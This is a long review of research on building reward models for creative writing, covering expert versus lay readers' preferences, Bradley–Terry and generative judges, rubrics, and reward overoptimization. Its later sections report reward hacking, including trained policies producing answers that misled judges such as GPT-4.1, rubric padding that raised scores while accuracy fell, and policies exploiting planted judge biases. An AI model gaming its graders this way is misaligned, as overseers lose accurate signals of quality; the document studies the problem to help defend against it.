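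Majority votes make individual preferences look stronger than they are. Chakrabarty and colleagues report single choices as odds ratios, which look more extreme still. For fine-tuned prose, they report that an expert had a 58% chance of choosing the AI passage, with an odds ratio of 1.87, roughly the square of the ordinary odds (0.58/0.42 = 1.38). By the same conversion, their ratio of 0.13 for prompted prose means that an expert chose the AI passage about one time in four, while the general readers' ratio of 1.82 means that they chose it about 57% of the time. The general readers' preference is modest but clear in a panel of 516, whereas the earlier result from 131 lay readers was inconclusive. Fine-tuning did not close the gap between the groups, as general readers in the larger panel chose the fine-tuned passage 70% of the time, compared with 58% for experts.

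The models date from 2024, so the experts' rejection of prompted prose may not apply to current systems. The reversal is also based on only 30 passages from fine-tuned models, one for each author, each compared with three human passages. Some of the difference in agreement may come from effort, because the experts earned $75 for ten comparisons, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour and may have chosen less carefully.

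The experts seem to have agreed with each other partly because they had learned to recognize AI prose, but they must have shared some other standard as well. A detection program identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, and the experts were less likely to choose passages with high detection scores. The program caught only 3% of the fine-tuned passages, yet the experts agreed more on pairs with those passages than on pairs with prompted ones.

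### What each group rewards

Expert and lay readers both had to explain their choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay readers praised writing that flowed, was well organized or was easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or powerful without saying what made it so. One lay reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for them. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the lay readers' 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They praised specific observations about a character's motives, concrete images and a distinctive narrative voice, and they objected to passages that explained too much.

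These explanations may not be the real reasons for the choices. Creative-writing programmes train people to justify their opinions of a text, so experts might give better reasons even where their preferences were no better founded. When the researchers later told 21 of the writers which passages were AI-written, one worried about having looked "primarily for just readability" and having passed over something more unusual. Readability is close to what the lay readers said they wanted.

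In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) inferred what readers value from how they scored stories. They combined five collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories the reader had scored higher. They then sorted the readers into two clusters based on how much each feature contributed to the predictions, without using information about who was an expert.

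Most of the business students and online workers fell into one cluster, and most of the critics and professional writers fell into the other. Literature students were split between the two. Sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading mattered more in the mainly lay cluster, where readers tended to favour elaborate sentences in a text that was still easy to read. Range of themes, sentence rhythm and emotional variation mattered more in the mainly expert cluster. The stories experts preferred were less uniformly cheerful, and each sentence followed less predictably from the one before.

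The clusters fit the explanations that Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Only 13 of the 101 readers were critics or professional writers, and they never read the same stories as the lay readers. The business students compared film synopses by ordinary writers with those of a small language model and preferred the AI's in 58% of comparisons. One panel of experts compared stories from *The New Yorker* with stories by older chatbots and preferred the AI's in 2%. A feature can affect readers' choices only if it varies among the stories they compare, so the clusters may partly reflect which stories each person read. Giving both groups the same stories would show whether they do.

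### Sharper perception or a school's conventions

If experts agree with each other but not with the public, they may, like the men who tasted the key, be noticing things that other readers miss. They may also have learned what to admire from similar training. Both can be true of the same person, and most of the studies above can't separate the two explanations.

Some evidence suggests that experts make finer distinctions. In a study of flower arrangements that Kaufman and Baer cite, differences between the designs accounted for twice as large a share of the variation in professionals' ratings as in students'. But shared training would produce the same result if, for example, every florist had been taught to prize asymmetry.

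*Warm, lively, rough?* tests Hume's idea more directly. The researchers reasoned that if trained viewers perceive a real effect in a painting, they should agree about it more than untrained viewers do. Fifty art history students and 50 psychology students rated three abstract artworks on 14 scales, such as warm–cold and passive–active. The art historians knew far more about art, but they did not consistently agree more. For liking, the beholder index, which is the private share of stable taste, was 0.81 among the art historians and 0.91 among the psychology students. For passive–active it was 0.94 and 0.61, so the art historians agreed less on that scale. Either sharper perception or a taught convention should have made the art historians agree more, so the results are evidence equally against both, though not strong evidence, because there were only three artworks and no significance test.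 People who make art might also differ from people who study it.

Mutter and Hübner asked people with different levels of training in art and design to arrange seven black discs into a picture. Raters at every level broadly agreed on which pictures were beautiful in one experiment, where the aim was beauty, but this agreement broke down in the other, where the aim was creativity. The more creative the experts found a picture in that experiment, the less beautiful the two least experienced groups tended to find it (correlations of −0.53 and −0.44). The 12 experts agreed moderately with each other about creativity but not at all about beauty.

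Mutter and Hübner tested whether raters favoured pictures by trained makers. Experts' creativity ratings correlated with the makers' expertise at 0.24, and the two novice groups' ratings at −0.35 and −0.28. The researchers conclude that only the experts could identify creative people, but the experts' result was significant at the usual threshold only because the test was one-sided. Makers and raters also reported their own expertise, and many came from the same design school. The experts may have been recognizing their school's style, and the novices disliking it.

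Novices can pick up an expert standard quickly. In a small study described by Kaufman and Baer, five people with graduate training in psychology looked at some drawings alongside experts' scores. They then rated 20 new drawings, and their scores correlated with those of five artists at 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for creativity. They probably learned which visible features the artists rewarded, rather than how to judge drawings as an artist would. But untrained raters sometimes do fairly well on drawings too. In one of Amabile's studies, their ratings of children's drawings correlated with experts' at 0.69.

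Researchers could get better evidence by making a known change to a story, such as letting the narrator mention something she could not have seen. Readers would try to find the change first and then say whether they mind it. If experts find more of these changes than ordinary readers do, they perceive more. If experts from different traditions, such as literary workshops and crime publishing, find the same changes but disagree about whether they harm the story, their schools have taught them different values.

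In another experiment, researchers could randomly assign novices to learn from one tradition or the other. If training mainly sharpens perception, both groups should get better at spotting changes and grow more alike in their preferences. If it mainly passes on conventions, each group's preferences should move towards those of its teachers. Researchers could also show lay readers what an expert had noticed and let them choose again. If some readers changed their minds and applied the new preference to new texts without further prompting, that would be some evidence that the expert had seen something they had missed. This last experiment would be especially useful to a developer who wants to know what lay readers would prefer on reflection.

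### What the choice does to a reward

A reward based on the MFA readers' choices would probably discourage cliché and over-explanation and encourage specific detail about characters. It would also carry over any preferences peculiar to 28 mostly young writers from American programmes, and the model might apply them even when a user only wants a bedtime story. A reward based on general readers would favour prose that is easy to follow, which suits instructions or a news summary. It would do less to remove the habits that experts dislike, because general readers did not mark down passages that a detection program recognized as AI-written.

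Experts agree with each other more, so a developer needs fewer of them, but pays more for each judgement. At the contest's rate of $7.50 per comparison, 100,000 expert comparisons would cost $750,000. Semi-experts, or novices who have studied experts' scores, are a reasonable substitute if someone has checked that their ratings match the experts' on that kind of text. The students' results for poems and for stories show why the check has to be repeated for each kind of text.

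Kaufman and Baer's examples suggest that judges should be chosen to suit the purpose. They doubt that prize-winning poets would be the ideal judges of nine-year-olds' poems, and they think an audience award may predict a film's earnings better than critics do. By the same reasoning, a literary magazine and a customer-service department should not train their models on the same reward.

The choice between experts and general readers as judges also matters more for some drafts than for others. In the contest, a reward that copied the experts would have favoured the human writing over the prompted AI passages, while one that copied the general readers would have slightly favoured the AI. Both would have favoured the fine-tuned AI passages over the human writing. Before paying for a full set of ratings, a developer can have both groups compare a few hundred of the model's own drafts and see how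 often they choose differently.

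## How a reward model learns from disputed judgements

After deciding whose judgement to use, a developer has to turn the readers' choices into a number. Most reward models do this with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It works well when readers agree, but when they disagree it preserves only the overall split and not the reason for it. Some newer designs lose the split as well.

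### From pairs to a single score

The developer first shows readers two poems written for the same prompt and asks which is better. These choices are easier to combine than marks because they don't depend on how strict each reader is. *UniCreative* (2026) points out that a mark of eight out of ten is ambiguous without a fixed reference, and that a strict reader may give six to a poem that another reader would give eight.

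The Bradley–Terry model gives each poem a reward r and assumes that the chance of a reader preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) )

A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. To obtain r, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, added one layer to a language model so that it outputs a number for each text. They then adjusted all the model's weights to minimize

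L = −log σ( r_chosen − r_rejected )

When the model already scores the chosen poem 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is only 0.05 and the weights hardly change. The loss rises to 3.05 if the chosen poem scores 3 points lower, and the correction is large. After training, the model can score a single poem that no reader has seen.

Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter, since adding ten points to every harbour poem's score would not change the predictions. Giving each poem a single score also forces the poems into one ranking. Suppose three readers rank three poems A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences, and the best fit gives the poems equal scores, as if no reader had a preference.

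### What a 60/40 split leaves out

Suppose 60 of 100 readers choose poem A. For a reward gap d, the average loss is

L(d) = −0.6 · log σ(d) − 0.4 · log σ(−d)

It is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, so the model settles on d = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

This result could come from readers who all find the poems nearly equal and would each pick A six times out of ten, or from 60 readers who would always pick A and 40 who would always pick B. The labels, the reward gap and the remaining loss are the same in both cases. Recruiting more readers of the same kind only makes the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

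Asking the same readers again would distinguish slight preferences from firm ones. Readers with a slight preference would repeat their choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while readers with a firm one would always repeat it. Giving everyone poem A does little harm if every preference is slight, but if there are two firm camps, 40 readers get a poem they would never have chosen. Even a small reward gap can make the policy strongly favour one poem: with the penalty coefficient β at 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy makes a poem with this lead 58 times as probable as a rival that was equally likely before training.

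Developers often remove some of the disagreement before training. If three readers judge each pair and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, A wins 64.8% of the time and the gap grows to 0.61, even though the readers' opinions haven't changed.

### Judges that write out their reasons

A *generative reward model* writes its verdict as text, often after an analysis. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, built one for stories. They began with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations for which professional screenwriters had recorded a preference but no reasons. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each pair on qualities such as coherence and originality and chose a winner. The researchers kept an analysis only if Gemini chose the screenwriter's preferred story in both orders of presentation. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the analyses that passed,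 about 1,400 in all.

The smaller model was then trained by reinforcement learning on the pairs that had failed the filter and on new pairs on which several LLMs agreed. It wrote several analyses of each pair and received +1 when its verdict matched the label and −1 when it did not. Confident mistakes counted 1.5 times as much as hesitant ones. The extra weight makes sense if the model has misread a story, but it also applies if the screenwriter simply has unusual taste.

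The written reasons make a verdict easier to inspect, but they came from Gemini, and the reinforcement learning rewarded only the verdict. This training also preserves less information about a 60/40 split in the labels than Bradley–Terry does. If 60% of the labels are for A, a judge that always chooses A will match 60% of them, while one that chooses A 60% of the time will match only 52%. Training therefore favours the judge that always chooses the majority answer.

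When a judge compares drafts in pairs, training also needs a way to turn its choices into rewards for a whole group of drafts. Li and colleagues pick one draft at random as a reference, then give +1 to each draft that beats it and −1 to each that loses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each draft with the answer the policy gives when it always takes the most probable next word. It runs each comparison in both orders and averages the results. This precaution is necessary with some judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that when the order of two creative texts was swapped, GPT-4o-mini picked the same position both times in 78.7% of pairs.

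### Rubrics and mixed rewards

Rubric scoring breaks the verdict into parts. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, had Gemini 3 Flash score stories on six qualities, including character depth and distinctive voice, worth up to 100 points in total (P). It also scored ten faults, including cliché and over-explanation, worth up to 151 points (N). With an open-ended bonus B and penalty D of up to eight points each, the formula is

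score = P − N + B − D

A story scores 47 if it earns 70 points for its qualities, loses 25 for its faults and gets a 2-point bonus. The researchers divide this score by 108, the highest possible, and adjust the result for repetition and wrong length to get the reward.

A rubric shows a developer which fault lowered a story's score the most, which a Bradley–Terry score does not. But someone has to decide how much character depth makes up for a cliché, and readers disagree about that too. The experts who rated biomedical papers differed mostly in how they weighted the papers' qualities. A rubric with one set of weights replaces raters' different priorities with the developer's. The list of faults may also be incomplete. Rajendhran and colleagues added "overwrought language" to theirs only after models trained towards the positive qualities started writing purple prose.

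Xu and colleagues train a model to write the rubric. It proposes criteria for each prompt, a second model uses them to compare two answers, and both models receive a reward if the verdict matches the recorded preference. The two models take turns to train, starting with the judge, because early rubrics vary so much that they would make the judge's training unstable. The method raised accuracy on reward-model tests by an average of 4.7%. However, a criterion can help predict preferences without being the reason for them. If readers chose certain poems for their endings and those poems were also short, a criterion favouring brevity would receive the reward.

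*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a model that scores writing quality with one that checks objective constraints such as word limits. If the two scores had fixed weights, a beautiful 900-word story could beat a plainer one that respects a 500-word limit. The method therefore adjusts the weight of the constraint check for each group of drafts, so that any draft that breaks a constraint scores below the group's average and the model becomes less likely to produce it. Experts preferred the resulting models in 72.75% of comparisons.

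The Bradley–Terry loss works well when there is little to dispute. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model answer the same writing request repeatedly, with more of its requirements removed each time. Each answer should therefore follow the original request less well than the one before. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs made this way ranked answers with a correlation of 0.946 to the expected order, compared with 0.957 for human annotators. Following instructions is a different skill from writing well, but the result suggests that the difficulty with poems comes more from the labels than from the loss.

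### Keeping the disagreement

A *distributional* reward model predicts the spread of ratings. On a seven-point scale it outputs seven probabilities, one for each mark, and training raises the probability of the marks readers gave. Suppose everyone gives the harbour poem a 4, while half the readers give a sonnet a 1 and half give it a 7. Both poems average 4, but their predicted distributions differ, so the developer can decide whether to favour safe poems or divisive ones. The spread still mixes taste with error, and the developer can separate them only if some readers have rated the same poem twice.

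Image researchers have used this design for years. NIMA, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, predicts the share of viewers who would give a photograph each score from 1 to 10. It learned from AVA, a collection of about 250,000 photographs with roughly 200 votes each. The photographs and votes come from DPChallenge, a website where photography enthusiasts enter contests and score one another's work.

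A later predictor from LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, outputs a single score. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, turns an image into a list of numbers, and a small second network turns the list into a rating. The predictor learned from ratings in AVA and from people's ratings of AI-generated pictures and logos. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used it to select training pictures, so the tastes of contest photographers and early users of AI art influenced which pictures the generator learned from. Other image reward models use the Bradley–Terry approach and learn from people's choices between two generated pictures.

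A *personal* reward model estimates a separate score for each reader. One simple version is

r_j(x, y) = r(x, y) + u_j · f(x, y)

where r is the shared score, f(x, y) is a list of features of the text, and u_j holds reader j's own weights for those features. Suppose the model learns a gap of +4 in favour of poem A for 60 readers and −4 for the other 40. It then predicts that 59.6% of all choices will go to A, almost the same as a model with a single gap of 0.41, but it also predicts who will choose which poem.

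To fit such a model, the developer needs enough choices from each reader to reveal a pattern. A new user's u_j starts at zero, so the model gives them the shared score. The possible gain depends on how much of people's taste is private, and the earlier calculation for paintings and faces suggests it would be much larger for abstract art than for faces. The policy also needs an input that identifies the reader. Without one, the developer has to combine the personal scores into one again.

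### How well the scores match readers

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test of whether models can recognize the better of two texts when neither contains obvious errors. Twenty language models wrote answers to requests in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals. A filter removed the roughly 15% with serious grammatical errors, false statements or clear departures from the request, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. The final test has 1,800 pairs, two-thirds of them in English, in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the lengths were not too different. The length matching was loose, since the lengths of the preferred English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

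Four ordinary reward models, each of which outputs a single number, chose the preferred text in 52.7% of pairs on average, and 14 LLM judges did so in 53.9%. Guessing would give 50%. Three reward models that reason first averaged about 65% across English and Chinese. Ying and colleagues instead contrast the first two averages with 81.8%, the English score of the best reasoning model. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%.

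The low average for ordinary reward models also needs caution. One of the four was built to grade mathematics, and its English scores are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. A third model scored 62.6% in English, far above what chance would produce over 1,200 pairs. None of the four was trained on these pairs, so the test measures how well their general training transfers to creative writing, not the most a Bradley–Terry model could learn about it.

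Studies that train both kinds of model on stories disagree about whether reasoning helps:

| Test | Single-number reward model | LLM judge without special training | Reward model that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench | 52.7% (average) | 53.9% (average) | about 65% (average), 81.8% (best, English) |
| LitBench | 78% | 73% (best) | 72% |
| 500 pairs labelled by screenwriters (Li and colleagues) | 54.1% | 62.0% (best) | 68.3% |

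Fein and colleagues built LitBench from a Reddit forum where members write stories for shared prompts and vote for the ones they like. They used only stories with at least ten votes. In every pair, the winner had clearly more votes despite being posted later, and across the dataset winners were shorter than losers as often as they were longer. Careful selection mattered more than volume. Small models trained on two looser datasets, one with about a million pairs, levelled off at 65% and 70%.

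A generative model that gave only its verdict also reached about 78%, so the written reasoning seems to have caused the drop to 72%. Fein's team trained the reasoning model to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1 but did not then reward it for correct verdicts. That extra stage raised the largest judge in Li's study from 63.1% to 68.3%. Its absence can't be the whole explanation, because Li's judge already beat the Bradley–Terry model after imitation alone. The amount of data may also matter. Fein's Bradley–Terry model learned from 43,827 pairs of the same kind as the test pairs, about ten times as many as the screenwriters had labelled. A model with less data may do better if it can draw on what it has already learned about stories.

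Reasoning did not consistently help the LLM judges in Ying's test either. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, a standard model, scored 68.7%. Newer judges have done little better. Chen and colleagues tested several on a sample of the same pairs and found accuracies between 51% and 64%, with GPT-5.2 at 52.7%. Stronger models have appeared since, so these results may not apply to the best judges of late 2026.

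A reward model that accurately predicts one group's votes may not do as well with other readers. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, then used their best Bradley–Terry model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Online workers preferred the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the other 41%. This is well below the model's 78% accuracy on Reddit votes, even though the workers were comparing its top and bottom picks. Reddit votes combine many people's opinions, which makes them easier to predict than one worker's choice. The workers may also have had different tastes from Reddit voters, who Fein and colleagues noticed often favoured twists and humour.

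*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, asking models to pick the best of four stories, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored 66.3%, the best result for an existing model, and the researchers' own reward model reached 75.0%. Several ordinary reward models did worse than guessing. But four LLMs ranked most of the candidates before people checked the results, which may have favoured LLM judges. The training data for the researchers' model also contains less human preference than its description suggests. About 46,000 of the 100,000 pairs rely on human stories, and for most of these the researchers assumed that the original is better than a machine's rewrite or that human guidance improves a continuation. An LLM labelled the rest.

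Judges that give each text a separate mark can fail more completely. In Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, people and an LLM judge rated 100 human and 100 AI stories without knowing who had written them. People gave the AI stories an average of 3.27 out of 5 for creativity, while the LLM judge gave every one a 5. Such a judge would be useless as a reward for creativity because it would give all of a policy's drafts the same mark. The judge's marks did vary for the human stories, but they correlated only weakly with people's marks for creativity (a rank correlation of 0.23) and not at all for surprise (0.01).

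### What a rubric can put into words

More detailed instructions do not always make judges more accurate. In Chen's tests, rubrics raised judges' average accuracy on one set of research reports from 54.8% to 70.8%, but barely changed it for creative writing, where it went from 57.7% to 57.8%.

One possible reason is that some qualities are hard to convey to a model in words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* tests this for 1,270 criteria, including some for jokes, stories and peer reviews. One model labels a set of texts by a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees the texts and labels but not the criterion, and writes down the rule it infers. The labelling model then applies the original criterion and the inferred rule to new texts. The more closely the two sets of labels match, the better the concept has passed from one model to the other.

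Spangher's team searched for the best wording of each criterion and repeated the test with 14 models of different sizes. As a benchmark, they used simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. The criteria fell into three groups:

| Result | Criteria | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passes about as well as the simple rules | 321 | Local patterns, such as a joke's setup and punchline |
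| Still improving in the largest models | 884 | Whole-text structure, such as a consistent fictional world |
| Levels off below the simple rules | 65 | Matters of identity and audience, such as comic voice or a community's in-jokes |

Criteria in the middle row may pass between stronger models, but that is an extrapolation. The 65 criteria that level off all stayed below the benchmark even with GPT-5.6, which is much stronger than any of the 14 models. Giving the second model 90 labelled texts instead of 30 did not help, and adding examples to the wording of the criterion made little difference.

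Yet people often agree about these concepts. The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 concepts and classed agreement as moderate or high for 28. For example, annotators largely agreed about whom a dark-humour meme was mocking (kappa .72). But people barely agree when they rate what makes a joke get laughs (.12), even though models can pass this on or may learn to.

An important weakness of the method is that two models can agree on a rule that misses what people mean by the criterion. The grouping of individual criteria is also uncertain, since 163 had less than a 60% chance of staying in the same group when the researchers resampled the data.

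In a rubric, then, a criterion such as "the ending does not restate the opening" probably needs only a clear sentence. A criterion about the structure of a whole story needs testing on the model that will act as judge, and again whenever the developer replaces that model. For comic voice, a longer definition is unlikely to help much. The developer could instead train a reward model on the choices of readers who know that kind of comedy, because a Bradley–Terry model needs no definition of what the readers are responding to. Spangher's team did not test this approach, and such a model might learn some other feature that the chosen texts share.

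A developer can check whether a criterion works by having several people and the LLM judge apply it to the same texts. Agreement between two LLM judges is not enough, because they may share a misunderstanding. If the people agree with one another but not with the judge, the developer can try new wording or train on the people's labels. If the people still disagree once the wording is clear, the developer will have to choose between their judgements or model them separately.

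## How models raise the score without raising the quality

A judge that usually agrees with readers still overrates some outputs, and training makes those outputs more common. The judge's score can therefore keep rising after the writing has stopped improving. Most experiments on this problem use a stronger model in place of human readers, which makes them affordable, but the stronger model may overrate the same outputs.

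### Picking the luckiest draft

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is *best-of-n* sampling, in which a model writes n drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose four harbour poems deserve marks of 5, 6, 7 and 6, and the judge's errors, which average zero, are +1, +2, −2 and −1. The scores are then 6, 8, 5 and 5. The second poem is only as good as the average of the four, but it wins because the judge overrated it the most.

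With many drafts, assume that quality and error both follow a bell curve, with equal spread and no connection between them. On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical draft is then real and half is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for the real share of the gain:

Var(quality) / [ Var(quality) + Var(error) ]

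Under this rule a higher score always means higher expected quality. Selection wastes some effort on luck but does no damage.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose a judge scores 999 of every 1,000 drafts exactly right. The remaining draft is a poem two standard deviations below average, but a trick in it earns a score six standard deviations above average. The table gives the winning draft's expected score and quality, both in standard deviations of quality above the average draft.

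| Drafts | Random error: score | Random error: quality | Rare trick: score | Rare trick: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.0 | −0.1 |

With 1,000 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trick, and the draft the judge picks is on average slightly worse than one picked at random. This judge would probably get a perfect score on a test of a few hundred poems. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because each time the trick is rewarded, the model becomes more likely to use it again.

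Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge that is equally generous to every draft does not cause this problem, because the ranking of the drafts stays the same. A policy can do badly without moving far from its starting point if it already sometimes uses a trick that raises the score without improving the writing.

### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the team used a "gold" reward model with six billion weights instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion weights, on most of those labels. They optimized policies against the small models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first, then fell, while the small model's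 score kept rising.

They described the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the judge's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 drafts, and the gain falls to zero at d = 4. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

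Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimization but reached its peak at almost the same distance. Normally distributed errors that were independent of quality could not have made the gold score fall, so the reward models must have had errors of another kind, perhaps like the rare trick above.

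Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

The traditional remedy is the KL penalty. In Gao's experiments, it raised the reward model's score at a given KL distance but did not measurably raise the gold score. Its effect on quality was the same as stopping training early. A penalty of the right size stops the policy near the gold score's peak, but the developer has to know where that peak is.

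Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the peak to the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, they find that the gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

If the permitted divergence K is smaller than log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the policy misses possible improvements. If K is larger, the data contain too little information to guide the extra movement, and the policy risks following the reward model's errors. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Under the formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Some of the tests added random noise to the labels, but all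 of them assumed a single true ranking, which readers with different tastes do not have.

### Judges that reason

A more capable judge should make fewer errors for a policy to exploit. Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge is safer to train against when it reasons before scoring. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family on its scores for about 164,000 answers. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out reasoning learned from the gold judge. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies, with four to eight billion weights each, for up to 1,200 steps.

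When the judges scored without reasoning, most policies reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, but the gold judge's scores for all of them had fallen badly by the end. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak but did not prevent it.

With reasoning judges of four and eight billion weights, the gold score rose too, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. One of these policies, built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, placing it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. It did so with answers that misled the graders, including the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, which had played no part in its training. Changing the gold judge's instructions to warn about such answers did not help. The other two policies did less well on the benchmark.

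Measuring each judge's agreement with the gold judge would not have predicted these results. The 14-billion-weight judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the four-billion-weight judge with reasoning did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 against 0.86), yet policies trained with the larger judge collapsed when the gold judge scored them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, reports a similar mismatch. A checklist-based judge did worse than specialized reward models on a standard test but trained better policies.

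Liu and colleagues also tried several changes to the judge. A judge that reasoned briefly, in about 43 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 982, was easier to exploit. Rubrics written by the gold judge raised a non-reasoning judge's agreement with it but did not stop the decline. Reasoning judges that were not trained on the gold judge's reasoning failed much like judges that did not reason. Training on that reasoning may have given judges the gold judge's blind spots along with its standards, which would explain why the same answers misled both.

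Pairwise comparison did not solve the problem either. When a reasoning judge compared each draft with the others in its group, the policy trained on those comparisons won 90.8% of the creative-writing comparisons, again by misleading GPT-4.1. Training also took about six times as long.

An *ensemble* combines several judges, for example by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. This removes errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that the judges share. Aouad and colleagues note that ensembles have reduced over-optimization in earlier work, and the title of a paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues says that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. In Liu's experiment, an ensemble of gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would have offered little protection. But both are OpenAI models, so the result does not show whether adding a judge from another company would have helped.

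### Gaming the grader and gaming the rubric

A policy can score well on a rubric because the grader wrongly marks a criterion as met, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At Scale AI, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). Three leading models from different companies then checked the results.

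To find grading errors, the researchers looked at criteria that the grader had only just begun to mark the policy as satisfying. On medical questions, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the weak grader's new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader made about seven times as many such errors, but both graders made the same kinds. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the one the rubric required.

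The strong grader did not protect against an incomplete rubric. The three checkers preferred the trained medical model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, and less than 9% went to accuracy or to leaving something out, so adding material was the easiest way to score.

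Strengthening the grader still helped, cutting the fall in overall medical quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. Reducing the remaining loss requires a different rubric, with more criteria for faults. The story rubric of Rajendhran and colleagues puts much more emphasis on faults, which can outweigh qualities.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found an easy way to decide when to stop training. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers when the rubric was hidden. This gap narrows as the policy learns the rubric's requirements. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing in mid-training, within 100 steps of the point where the checkers' scores peaked, while the grader's scores showed no sign that training should stop.

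### How soon a policy finds a bias

Real judges have many overlapping biases, so it is hard to say when a policy begins to exploit one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in an ordinary LLM judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. Because they recorded the score with and without the bonus, they could see when the two scores diverged and when the feature became common among high-scoring answers. The table gives the training step at which both had happened.

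| Planted bias | Instruction-following tasks | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | no hacking seen | 68 |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed format | 301 | no hacking seen |

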